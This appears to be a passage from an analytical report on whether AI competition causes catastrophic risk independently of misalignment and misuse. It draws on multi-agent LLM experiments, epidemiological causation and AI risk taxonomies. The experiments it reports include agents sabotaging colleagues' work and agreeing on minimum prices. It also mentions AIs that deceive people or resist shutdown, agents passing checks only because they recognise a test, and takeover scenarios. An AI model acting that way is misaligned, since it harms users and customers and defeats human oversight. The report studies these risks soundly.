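Researchers study conflicting interests through social dilemmas, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if they all do. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example in which each player has one unit per round and can keep it or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides the result equally among the players, including those who contributed nothing.

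If four players all contribute, each ends up with 2 units. If one keeps its unit while the others contribute, it ends up with 2.5 and they get 1.5 each. If all four keep their units, each has 1. Contributing a unit returns only half a unit to its contributor, so a player always ends up with more by keeping it. The incentive to keep it grows with the size of the group, because in a group of 64 a contributor gets back only about 0.03 units.

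Willis and colleagues asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies for this game and two others. In the second game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third, players harvest a shared resource, such as a forest, that runs out if they take too much. The researchers asked for strategies that served either the player's own interests or the group's. The models then turned their strategies into code, so running groups of up to 256 players took little compute.

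In the contribution game, groups that used only GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies did almost as badly as the rules allow. Groups that used only Gemini's selfish strategies still did fairly well, because those strategies cooperated more until the last round. So agents that serve only their own users can easily leave the whole group badly off, though they don't always.

Agents told to maximise their own points predictably act selfishly when the payoffs favour it, but they can cooperate much more when the rules change. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. When they played once and had no way to make a deal, the newer models almost always acted selfishly, and on average the players achieved only 7% of what they could have gained by cooperating. With the same selfish goal, they achieved 59% when they played the same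 partner repeatedly, 70% when they could delegate their choice to a mediator, and 80% when they could sign contracts that paid players for cooperating.

This supports the claim that capable agents can help their principals escape a trap. But the software enforced every contract, and rival states lack such enforcement. Letting players see how strangers had behaved before, which needs no enforcement, raised the figure only to between 23% and 32%.

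Agents can also get in each other's way in settings closer to ordinary work. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that shared a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. In another experiment, agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged each other's work, although 98% of the runs with the newer model Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some of this was probably misalignment, since a user who wants a job done doesn't usually want the agent to sabotage a colleague's work.

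Agents that cooperate successfully can still harm other people. When Anthropic had agents run competing shops and told each to maximise its own profit, those that could talk privately agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents that couldn't talk matched each other's prices anyway. Each agent did well for its shop's owner, but customers would have paid higher prices.

### When less cooperative agents spread

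Part of the argument about competition between companies concerned which ones survive, and researchers can simulate this by letting successful agents multiply. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction to be selfish or to help the group. After every few games, each user looked at another user's results and sometimes copied that user's choices. The pressure to copy successful users was mild, but the process ran for 2,000 generations. A user with the worst possible score would copy one with the best possible score 73% of the time, and the reverse would happen 27% of the time.

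| Game | Users who still favoured the group: groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare: groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions doubled and shared | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Benefit if half contribute | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare runs from 0%, the worst total the rules allow, to 100%, the best. Small groups did better partly because some of them, by chance, contained only cooperative players, who earned a lot and attracted imitators. A group of 64 almost never contains only cooperative players. The players were also anonymous and couldn't communicate, which ruled out the kind of deal that helped in Tewolde and colleagues' experiments.

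*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which six players try to avert a disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 per player, they keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a disaster destroys all their savings with a probability the researchers set in advance.

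Four of the five models gave about 20 units at every risk level above zero. Four of the five also gave when the risk was zero and the money protected nobody, so giving was not necessarily a sign of responsible behaviour. When the prompt added that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5's average contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4. Much of the apparent cooperation was therefore a habit that one sentence could remove, but both models still gave about 20 units under the selfish instruction when there was a real risk.

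One player who gave too little could make the whole group fail. Qwen3-235B tended to give 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If its five partners give exactly 20 each, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target. With a 90% chance of disaster, Qwen can then expect to keep 2.2 of its remaining 22 units, and each partner can expect to keep 2 of its 20. If Qwen had given 2 more, all six would certainly have kept 20.

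Huynh and colleagues calculated which models would spread if players copied those who earned more, and the result depended on the size of the population. In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group. Qwen finishes slightly ahead of its partners even when it has made the whole group fail, so the others copy it. At a 90% risk, groups reached the target in 47% of games after this selection, compared with 76% if the models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that forms new groups at random, players also compete with players from groups that succeeded. Gemini, which almost always gave its exact share, then spread most at moderate and high risk.

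This result is compatible with the finding that larger groups do worse, because the two studies increased different things. Willis and colleagues increased the number of players who share one outcome, which makes each player's contribution matter less. Huynh and colleagues kept six players at each table and increased the number of tables. The benefit of adding tables may not extend to problems that affect the whole planet, because everyone shares one atmosphere and there is no other group to copy from.

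Selection can favour cooperation over selfishness. In Tewolde and colleagues' games, selection reduced the gains from cooperation from 7% to 2% when agents had no way to make deals. With contracts, mediators or repeated play, selection raised the gains to 99% or more, because agents that could use these arrangements well earned the most.

Training can have a similar effect to selection. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several models on social dilemmas and rewarded each agent only for its own score. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models were fairly cooperative at first and became greedy as training went on. Another training method, which also accounts for how an agent's choices affect its partner's rewards, produced cooperative agents in most runs. These agents cooperated with each other and punished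 partners that didn't cooperate. A new agent trained to score as high as possible against them also learned to cooperate.

### Telling the explanations apart

Großmann cites several experiments of this kind to argue that alignment doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups, but he concedes that none of them shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. A model may have a flaw that rarely appears when it works alone but often appears in a team. The group's bad result would then be a sign of misalignment in its members, so it wouldn't count under the residual-risk test.

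*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) partly avoids this problem because its agents have nothing to be misaligned about. In it, 24 copies of a model try to agree on one of two words. Copies with no preference between the words can still form groups that favour one, and a group may even settle on the word its members initially liked less. So a group's choice can differ from what its members want without any member doing anything wrong, though in this experiment neither choice harms anyone.

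Experiments in which agents cooperate are ambiguous too. The cooperation may come from habits that developers trained into the models, and competition might remove those habits. More capable models won't necessarily cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length were less cooperative in public goods games.

A better experiment would check the agents' individual decisions as well as the group's result. Suppose ten AI agents each run a simulated company for a different human owner, and all ten companies draw on a water supply that fails if they take too much. Beforehand, the owners write down what they want, including how much they care about the other owners. The researchers record every decision and what the agent knew when it made it. Judges who don't know how the simulation ended then decide whether each agent served its owner, told the owner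 what mattered and would have handed back control.

The researchers would replace any agent that failed these checks and run the simulation again. If the water still ran out when every agent had passed, hidden misalignment would be a much less likely explanation. They could then give all ten companies to one owner, keeping the agents and their information the same. If the water now lasted, the conflict between the owners would have caused the earlier shortage. If it still ran out, the more likely causes would be poor judgement or the way the agents divided the work.

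To test whether competition removes good habits, the owners would replace their agents over many generations. In one version they would copy the agents that earned the most, and in the other they would copy agents at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) includes a similar condition without selection, because strategies can change as models pass them on, even when success doesn't affect which agents are copied. If cooperation declined only when owners copied the highest earners, competition would be the cause.

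The judges would then repeat their checks on the surviving agents. If these agents now deceived their owners or refused to return control, competition would have acted as a risk factor by making them misaligned. If they passed but the water still ran out, competition would have caused the failure without misalignment. The researchers should also run a version in which the owners can sign binding contracts, since agents may fail only because they can't make deals.

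Even this experiment couldn't completely rule out misalignment. Großmann points to evidence that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know someone is watching, so some might pass the checks only because they recognised a test. The owners would also be volunteers with simulated companies, so they might heed a warning about the water more readily than a board that would lose real money, or less readily than a government whose citizens would go thirsty.

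## What can be inferred from the risk that remains?

The size of the residual risk wouldn't directly show whether competition and failed coordination are a source of risk or only risk factors, even if everyone trusted the figure and the definitions of misalignment and misuse didn't settle the answer in advance. People would probably call them a source if the figure were large and risk factors if it were close to zero. Epidemiologists have dealt with a similar difficulty for decades, because most diseases have several causes and people want to know how much each one matters.

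### Causes that work together

In 1957 the epidemiologist Abraham Lilienfeld defined a cause of a disease as a factor whose reduction makes the disease less common. This is in effect a test that removes one cause at a time. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2020), in *Educational note*, contrast this definition with a more general model that Kenneth Rothman published in 1976, in which causes act in combinations.

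*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates the model with a light switch. The light needs power, good wiring and a working bulb as well as the switch, but we tend to think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change. Each of these is a component cause. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of component causes that inevitably produces the effect.

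A disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component shared by all of them is a necessary cause. Nobody gets tuberculosis without the tuberculosis bacterium, though *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes that the bacterium is never enough by itself. Most causes contribute to a disease without being necessary or sufficient. Some people get lung cancer without smoking and many smokers never get it, but there would be far less lung cancer if nobody smoked.

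In these terms, structural pressure is a source of risk if it belongs to at least one sufficient cause that includes no misalignment and no misuse. It is only a risk factor if every sufficient cause it belongs to includes one or the other. A source doesn't have to be sufficient by itself. For example, two nuclear powers may distrust each other for decades without fighting, and a catastrophe may also require a new way to find submarines and a crisis in which someone feels pressed to strike first. So competition could still be a source of risk even though most competition does no great harm.

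The components can also act many years apart. Rothman and Greenland describe a person who permanently loses some of their balance after a head injury and, much later, slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both caused the fracture. Similarly, a race between two companies could lead one of them to skip some tests, leaving a flaw that kills people long after the race is over.

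### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Rothman and Greenland give hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, they would have had 3 cases instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. If they had never drunk alcohol, they would have had 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because each includes the cases that needed both smoking and alcohol.

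A single case of a disease can have many causes, so there is no upper limit to the sum of the shares attributed to each cause. This has confused experts. In the 1970s, scientists at the American National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work cause as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and so on, and argued that much less than 40% was left for work. Rothman and Greenland reject that argument because the shares can overlap, whatever the true figure was. *The causal pie model* lists five things that a lamp can't shine without, from the bulb to the power source, and describes the system as containing "500% causality".

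Someone who attributes 90% of the risk from AI to misalignment and misuse, and concludes that competition accounts for at most 10%, makes the same mistake as the critics.

### An example with invented numbers

The following probabilities of catastrophe are made up to show how the reasoning works. They aren't estimates of anything.

| | Without structural pressures | With structural pressures |
|---|---|---|
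| Without misalignment or misuse | 0.1% | 2% |
| With misalignment and misuse | 4% | 15% |

If the risk in a world without AI is also 0.1%, the residual risk is 1.9 percentage points. That is about 13% of the 14.9 points that AI adds in total.

Removing misalignment and misuse lowers the risk by 13 points, from 15% to 2%. Removing structural pressures instead lowers it by 11 points, to 4%. These cuts sum to 24 points, but removing all three would cut the risk by only 14.9 points. The difference of 9.1 points comes from catastrophes that need both kinds of cause, which are counted in both cuts because either removal would prevent them.

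So structural pressures acting alone could cause only 13% of the added risk, but removing them could eliminate 74% of it. Anyone who knew only the 13% figure would badly underestimate how much a treaty or regulation might reduce the risk.

To get shares that sum to the total, we have to decide how to divide the overlap. One way is to use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains from cooperation among the members of a group. The Shapley value of each removal is its average effect over every possible order. Removing structural pressures cuts 11 points if we do it first and 1.9 if we do it after removing misalignment and misuse, so its Shapley value is 6.45. Removing misalignment and misuse cuts 13 points if we do it first and 3.9 if we do it second, so its value is 8.45. The two values add up to the total of 14.9.

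Epidemiologists use the same calculation. In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) trace it to a 1995 paper by Eide and Gefeller and apply it to ten risk factors for stroke. They recommend averaging over a random sample of at least 1,000 orders, because ten factors can be removed in more than 3.6 million orders.

The 6.45 points are also the gain we should expect from removing structural pressures if there is an even chance that misalignment and misuse will already be gone. The gain is 11 points if both are certain to be present and 1.9 if both are certain to be gone. Rothman and Greenland make the same point about disease, where the strength of a cause depends on how common the other causes it acts with are. Competition between companies would become less dangerous as alignment improved, even if it stayed as fierce as ever.

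But a Shapley value is a way to divide responsibility for a catastrophe, not a fact about how it happens. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* (2026), a study of obstacles in digital health, uses such values to divide responsibility among the obstacles but treats the result as an allocation, "not as a causal claim". The values also depend on how we group the causes, even if the catastrophe happens in the same way. Suppose a catastrophe requires structural pressures, misalignment and misuse together. Structural pressures get a third of the responsibility if we count misalignment and misuse as two causes, but half if we count them as one.

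### Running the test in reverse

We can't use the residual-risk test to measure how much structural pressures add to the risk when misaligned systems and malicious people are also present. We need the reverse test, in which we remove only the structural pressures and see how far the risk falls. This is how Ord measures a risk factor.

The results of the two tests can differ greatly. In each row below, the total risk is still 15% and the risk from structural pressures alone is still 2%, so the residual is always 1.9 points. The rows differ only in the risk from misalignment and misuse alone.

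| Risk from misalignment and misuse alone | What removing structural pressures cuts | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.9 points | Misalignment and misuse do no damage without the pressures |
| 4% | 11 points | Many catastrophes need both |
| 13.1% | 1.9 points | The two effects add up exactly |
| 15% | 0 points | Misalignment and misuse would have caused every catastrophe anyway |

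The last row shows that the reverse test can mislead too. Structural pressures are a source of risk there because they can cause a catastrophe on their own, but removing them wouldn't reduce the risk because something else would do the same damage.

Even when the effects add up exactly, we can't conclude that the causes work separately. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, imagine two people, one who falls ill after either of two exposures and one who falls ill only after both. Each exposure alone makes one person ill, and the two together make both ill. The counts would be the same if each exposure acted separately on a different person.

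The 9.1 points in the main example are likewise a minimum for catastrophes that need both causes. Each case in which either cause would have been enough offsets one in which both were necessary. Cases of the first kind can make up at most 1.9 points, which is all that structural pressures cause alone, so catastrophes that need both make up between 9.1 and 11 points. This assumes that neither cause ever prevents a catastrophe, which may be wrong. For instance, fear of misaligned AI might persuade two governments to stop racing.

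Shulman's view implies something near the top of the table. He thinks competition is the main reason anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. A developer without rivals could keep such a system in the laboratory until it worked properly, or never release it. If he is right, reducing competition would also prevent much of the danger from misalignment. Competition could therefore be important even though he expects little risk to remain once AI is aligned.

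More recent writing supports this. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 interview, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that we won't have that time on the current trajectory. His group proposes a slower transition in which companies would have to share their AI algorithms, so that none could get ahead by finding better ones. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the proposal, quotes its description of the race as "a central upstream factor leading to high AI takeover risk".

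Removing an upstream cause also changes the causes that follow from it. In an example from Ferguson and colleagues, if everyone ate well, there would be fewer strokes, and fewer people would have high blood pressure for doctors to treat. Estimates that ignore these changes can be badly wrong about what each further step would achieve.

Competition affects misalignment in a similar way, so the reverse test has two versions. The first removes the pressures but leaves the same flawed systems in use, which gives the cut of 11 points. The second also lets developers use the extra time to fix their systems. If those fixes halved the 3.9 points that misalignment and misuse add by themselves, the total risk would fall to about 2%, a cut of about 13 points. The second version is more useful for deciding whether to slow a race, since developers would actually have the extra time.

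Removing misalignment can also change the pressures. States may race harder if they no longer fear their own AI, as the discussion of race models showed. The 2% in the example should therefore be the risk from the pressures in a world of aligned AI. Those pressures could be stronger than today's.

### What is the remaining risk made of?

A large residual risk wouldn't prove that structural pressures are a source of it, since the risk could come from honest mistakes like the failed climate repair mentioned earlier. In the example, the risk of catastrophe was 2%. Suppose it would still be 0.8% if all the aligned systems served a single council whose members trusted each other completely. Conflict between rival principals would then account for 1.2 percentage points, and the other 0.8 would come from such mistakes and from dangers unrelated to AI.

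A catastrophe can also require both a mistake and a conflict, as in the Flash War, which either better sensors or a treaty could prevent. Clifton's version depends heavily on poor judgement about bargaining, so it's weak evidence that structural pressures would be dangerous among competent actors.

The declining state that starts a preventive war and the thousand companies that ruin the air are better evidence, because in both cases fully informed people could still choose the harmful course. If either case is possible as described, and doesn't depend, even implicitly, on misalignment, misuse or an avoidable blunder, then structural pressures are a source of risk. The probability may be tiny, and we don't need to know its size to conclude this.

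A small remaining risk can still be a serious one. In the invented example, the residual is 1.9 percentage points. If we count each catastrophe as 100 million deaths, that is an expected loss of 1.9 million lives. This would be one of the most serious problems in the world, though much smaller than misalignment and misuse in the same example.

It's equally wrong to infer from a small remaining risk that structural pressures are only a risk factor. The remaining risk from AI would have to be exactly zero, and even then "only" would be misleading. Suppose the risk without AI is 0.1%, and that it stays there with structural pressures alone or with misalignment and misuse alone, but rises to 15% with all three. Structural pressures would then be purely a risk factor, yet removing them would eliminate all the risk that AI adds.

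### Does it make sense to ask for structure's share?

Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who both work on AI policy, argue that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk from AI is structural, as people often do. Following Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they treat structure as a perspective from which we can examine any risk, including accidents and misuse, because every risk can have structural causes. A terrorist attack, for example, has structural causes if companies had a commercial reason to sell a dangerous model without checking the buyers.

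They are right about proportions, and Rothman and Greenland explain why with an example about poultry. Some strains of fowl develop yellow legs, but only if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and considers it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and gives some of the birds white corn, thinks the trait comes from diet. Both genes and diet are necessary in every case, so there is no reasonable way to divide the responsibility between them.

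People who study AI could make the same mistake as the farmers. If every company were under the same competitive pressure and only some had misaligned systems, the disasters would all involve misalignment, and observers would blame it. They would instead blame haste if every company had equally flawed systems and only some rushed to release them.

However, neither removal test requires us to sort risks into structural and non-structural ones. Clarke and Whittlestone themselves suggest asking how much we could reduce a given risk by changing the incentives of the people involved, which is the reverse test. The answer here is 11 points, and it remains sensible even though misalignment and misuse get 13 points for many of the same catastrophes.

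Their objection does show that the reverse test is vague, because "structural pressures" aren't a single thing that anyone could remove. A merger of all AI companies would end the competition between them but could put a few people in control of everything. A treaty between the United States and China might slow their race without affecting a price war between companies. Anyone who gives a number for the effect of structure should say which incentives would change and what would replace them.

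### The few estimates that exist

Nobody seems to have published a probability for the residual risk as this report defines it. A few people have given numbers for something close to it, but those numbers depend on conditions that others can easily leave out when they repeat the numbers.

In his rough notes on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guessed that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment. He didn't say whether he meant each of these or both together. More importantly, his scenarios exclude a war that kills a billion people but leaves the survivors in charge, and permanent rule by a small group. Either could happen without misalignment or malice, so the residual risk could be much larger than a tenth of the rest, even if Davidson is right.

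In a 2021 reply to Critch, Shulman wrote that reasonably effective alignment of each AI with its own user would seem to "eliminate a supermajority of the risk". By such alignment he meant that roughly human-level systems try to help their users and don't lie to them or murder them. He wasn't assuming perfect alignment or an end to misuse, and he didn't say how large a supermajority he had in mind. In the invented example, removing misalignment and misuse eliminates 87% of the added risk, while removing structural pressures eliminates 74%. Shulman's estimate is therefore compatible with a very large role for competition.

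Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that, this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology and let it become less safe, until humanity died out against its will. He put the chance of a single system or group taking over the world this century at about 3% at most. Both estimates were well below what he would have given three years earlier, partly because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers more openly.

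Critch's 10% isn't a residual risk, because he didn't assume perfect alignment, and in his stories alignment gradually falls as companies hurry. Shulman pointed out that a rebellion by misaligned systems from several companies or countries might also count towards the 10%. The comparison of 10% with 3% is about how many actors are involved in the disaster, and we can infer little from it about whether their AI does what they want.

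By 2024 Critch was much more pessimistic. In addition to the 50% he gave to a gradual handover that ends in extinction, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) gives a 35% probability that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and dies out as a result. Together, these make an 85% probability of extinction by 2050. He can add the two figures because if a loss of control leads to extinction through an economy that no longer needs people, he counts it only under loss of control.

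Applied to the invented example, the same rule would give 13 points to misalignment and misuse and 1.9 to structural pressures. The opposite rule would give them 3.9 and 11 respectively. Critch's rule therefore assigns less risk to structural pressures, which makes his 50% more striking. By his figures, 77% of the futures that escape extinction from an early loss of control still end in extinction (50 out of 65). But AI systems in those futures could still be misaligned in less severe ways, and Critch blames the outcome partly on people who want AI to replace humanity. The residual-risk test would remove both factors.

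The closest thing to a numerical reverse test is in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025). Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover if strong international cooperation allows about ten years of careful safety work, and 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In the plans between these two, the American government secures a lead of one to three years, or a leading company uses a lead of a few months.

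If these estimates are roughly right, most of the danger from misalignment depends on how much time and effort people put into avoiding it. Competition does not explain all of the 68-point difference, because the world with a 7% risk also has leaders who take the danger seriously and spend heavily on safety, and a company with no rivals might do neither.

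## What does each answer imply for the categories of AI risk?

Anyone who lists AI risks has to decide where to put competition, even though nobody has measured how much danger it would pose on its own. The choice matters because companies and regulators can use these lists as checklists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into 24 kinds. The average framework covered 8 of the 24, and 7% of frameworks included risks from interactions between AI systems.

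### Four possible results

If no risk of catastrophe remains without misalignment and misuse, a list of risk sources needs only those two categories. Competition would be noted under both, since it leads developers to skip tests and sell dangerous models without checking the buyers, but it wouldn't get its own probability. A government that accepted this answer would judge an AI treaty by how much time it gave alignment researchers and how many dangerous models it kept from criminals. It could let the treaty lapse once both problems were solved.

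If a little risk would remain, competition needs its own entry as well as the notes. The entry should name particular disasters, such as a preventive war, because a broad third heading would make a small danger look like a third of the problem. Misaligned systems would still be the main reason to slow a race. But some work, such as an agreement that lets a rising power reassure a declining one, would be justified mainly by the risk from competition, and it would have to continue after researchers had solved alignment.

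If much of the risk would remain without misalignment or misuse, it needs more than one category. A preventive war, an unbreathable atmosphere and permanent rule by a small group have little in common except that aligned AI might not prevent them. A treaty that prevents the war may not protect the atmosphere. Governments would have to start working on all three before the technical problems were solved.

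The answer could also depend on how misalignment and misuse are defined. That would be useful to know, because each definition corresponds to something people could change. If much risk remains when each AI serves its own principal, but none when each serves humanity as a whole, then it matters a great deal whom developers align their systems with. A law requiring AI systems to give weight to outsiders might then achieve some of what a treaty would. If instead the risk disappears only when misuse includes recklessness, the remaining danger comes from people who know they are endangering others. Courts have long experience with such people, at least within one country. A list of AI risk categories should state its definitions and mark the entries that would change under different ones.

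### Where published lists put competition

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts AI races as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AI. It describes a race as competition that compels people to "deploy unsafe AIs or cede control to AIs". If a company deploys an unsafe AI that then turns on people, the race is a risk factor for misalignment, but if people hand control to AI that does exactly what they ask, the race may itself be a source of catastrophe.

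Much of their evidence concerns the first half. They argue that competition will favour AI systems that deceive people and resist being switched off, which is misalignment caused by competition. They also imagine military leaders who accept a 10% chance of disaster to avoid a 99% chance of losing a war. In one version, the disaster is losing control of superhuman weapons, which aligned AI would prevent. In the other, automated bioweapons research leaks a deadly pathogen, which could happen even with aligned AI.

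Hendrycks and colleagues think that failing to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. A race could be that dangerous purely as a risk factor, by making misalignment or misuse more likely, so calling it a separate source of risk makes sense only if it would still pose some risk without either.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* treats competition as an amplifier but has a separate category for systemic risks, which it says can arise even from "perfectly aligned AI systems". Including that category also implies that some risk would remain without misalignment or misuse. The paper's appendix retells Critch's Production Web, in which competition causes the catastrophe rather than just amplifying another danger. The list is consistent if systemic risks are outcomes and amplifiers are causes, but a reader who looks up competition will find only that it makes other risks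 worse.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* has an area for structural risks, which it defines as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems and that nobody could have prevented "simply by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". This definition is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent counterfactual and has the same weakness, because it would count twenty laboratories with misaligned systems as a structural risk. The area would therefore contain some risks even if the residual risk were zero.

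The paper warns that its four areas overlap and leave gaps. It defines misuse as a user causing harm against the developer's intent, so a developer who seizes power with an obedient AI falls into one of these gaps. That isn't misuse by this definition, and it isn't misalignment or a mistake either. It also isn't structural, because a change in one person's behaviour might have prevented it.

Critch and Russell avoid the problem in *TASRA* by sorting risks according to who is accountable. The first question in their decision tree is whether one identifiable group is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility", where they put the Production Web. If so, the next questions are whether the group's members expected a major impact, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they meant to hurt anyone. None of these questions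 requires a view about how much risk would remain with aligned AI, so the scheme would work with any of the four results. Critch and Russell do expect some risk to remain, since they say misalignment of individual systems isn't the only source of large-scale risk.

Slattery and colleagues list competition and its effects under several headings, including competitive dynamics, governance failure, power centralization and multi-agent risks. They define competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems", which makes it a risk factor. Their multi-agent risks include conflict that arises from incentives, which could be a source of risk. Separately, they classify risks by whether a human or an AI caused the harm. An incentive is neither, so a purely structural cause fits only under "Other".

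### Three cases in each scheme

A government might bomb its rival's data centres because it fears the rival's AGI. Thousands of companies might automate their work for ordinary commercial reasons, and a few owners might end up with lasting control that none of them planned. A firm might cut safety testing because its competitors are about to release their own models, and its AI might then cause a catastrophe.

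| Scheme | Preventive war | Power concentration nobody sought | Firm that cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | AI race, through automation (deliberate concentration is malicious use) | AI race and organisational risk, perhaps ending in rogue AI |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Closest to a sudden systemic risk | Systemic risk | Race dynamics as an amplifier, plus indifference if the firm knew the danger |
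| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Structural, if any leader in that position would have attacked | Structural | Misalignment or mistake, but structural if a rival would have released a similar system |
| *TASRA* | State weaponization if AI does the fighting | Diffusion of responsibility | Willful indifference, or "worse than expected" if the firm foresaw no serious risk |
| Slattery and colleagues | Weapons and mass harm if AI does the fighting, otherwise no close match | Power centralization | Competitive dynamics |
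| Residual-risk test | Source | Source, if the result is bad enough to count as a catastrophe | Risk factor if the AI was misaligned |

*TASRA* classifies the preventive war oddly if the attacker uses ordinary bombers and human pilots. The questions in its tree are about the people who created the AI, who in this case belong to the country under attack. If they built their AGI to cure diseases and never expected a war, the war counts as an AI project that turned out worse than expected. If they knew that a rival might attack, it may count as willful indifference. The scheme works much better for harm that AI does than for harm that people do out of fear of it.

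How we classify the firm depends on what its managers knew. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI companies may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety procedure. A firm might shorten one test, see nothing go wrong, and treat the shorter test as normal. If so, willful indifference is the wrong label, and looking for guilty managers would miss the problem.

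For the residual-risk test, it matters more whether the firm released a misaligned AI or an aligned one that made a fatal mistake, because only the aligned AI's catastrophe would still happen in a world without misalignment or misuse.

### Listing competition twice

Competition can be both a source of risk and a risk factor, so it seems reasonable to list it in both places. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly lists failure modes, such as conflict, separately from the risk factors that lead to them. In one of its examples, three risk factors contribute to a single failure: a conflict begins because the parties have different information, escalates because the situation is unstable, and continues because neither side can make a credible commitment.

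*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, makes the same distinction. It defines risk factors as properties that make failure more likely "without being failures themselves", and notes that a system can have several and still work well. Other common definitions blur the distinction. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses a standard definition of a risk source as something that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination". Competition meets that definition whether or not it could cause a catastrophe without misalignment or misuse.

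Double counting becomes a serious problem when each entry has its own probability. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 kinds of risk from the repository over three rounds. The experts saw each other's anonymous reasoning and could revise their answers. Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, the experts on average gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and dangerous capabilities 21.5%. (The threshold was much lower than 100 million deaths. More than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, was enough.)

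The chance of a catastrophe from at least one of the two depends on how much they overlap. Adding these figures gives 38.1%, which is correct only if the two never contribute to the same catastrophe. If they were independent, the chance would be 34.5%. But the survey defined competitive dynamics by the unsafe systems that a race leads developers to release, and its definition of dangerous capabilities covers mass harm from misuse, misalignment or system failure. If every catastrophe from competitive dynamics also counts as one from dangerous capabilities, the combined chance is only 21.5%.

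Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a similar overlap between the headings for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both. Their figures summarise the experts' beliefs about each heading separately and were not meant to be added together.

A table with a row for each scenario and a column for each cause can list competition twice without counting it twice. Each row below is a different way the first catastrophe could happen, and its probability, which is invented, appears under every cause that was necessary for it.

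| First catastrophe | Probability | Competition | Misalignment | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company rushes out a misaligned AI | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| A company neglects security to keep up, and terrorists steal its model | 2% | 2% | – | 2% |
| A developer with no rivals releases a misaligned AI | 1% | – | 1% | – |
| A state starts a war to stop a rival's aligned AGI | 1% | 1% | – | – |
| Total | 9% | 8% | 6% | 2% |

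The probabilities of the scenarios add up to 9%, but those of the three causes add up to 16% because two scenarios need two causes each and are counted under both. Competition is a source in the war scenario (1%) and a risk factor in scenarios with a combined probability of 7%.

The stolen model is based on an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, in which a race leads a company to spend less on security, one of its systems leaks, and someone uses it to do harm. This disaster involves three of their four sources of risk: an AI race, organisational risk and malicious use. They describe the connections clearly, but anyone who gave each source a probability would have to decide where to count the disaster.

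### Sorting risks by what could prevent them

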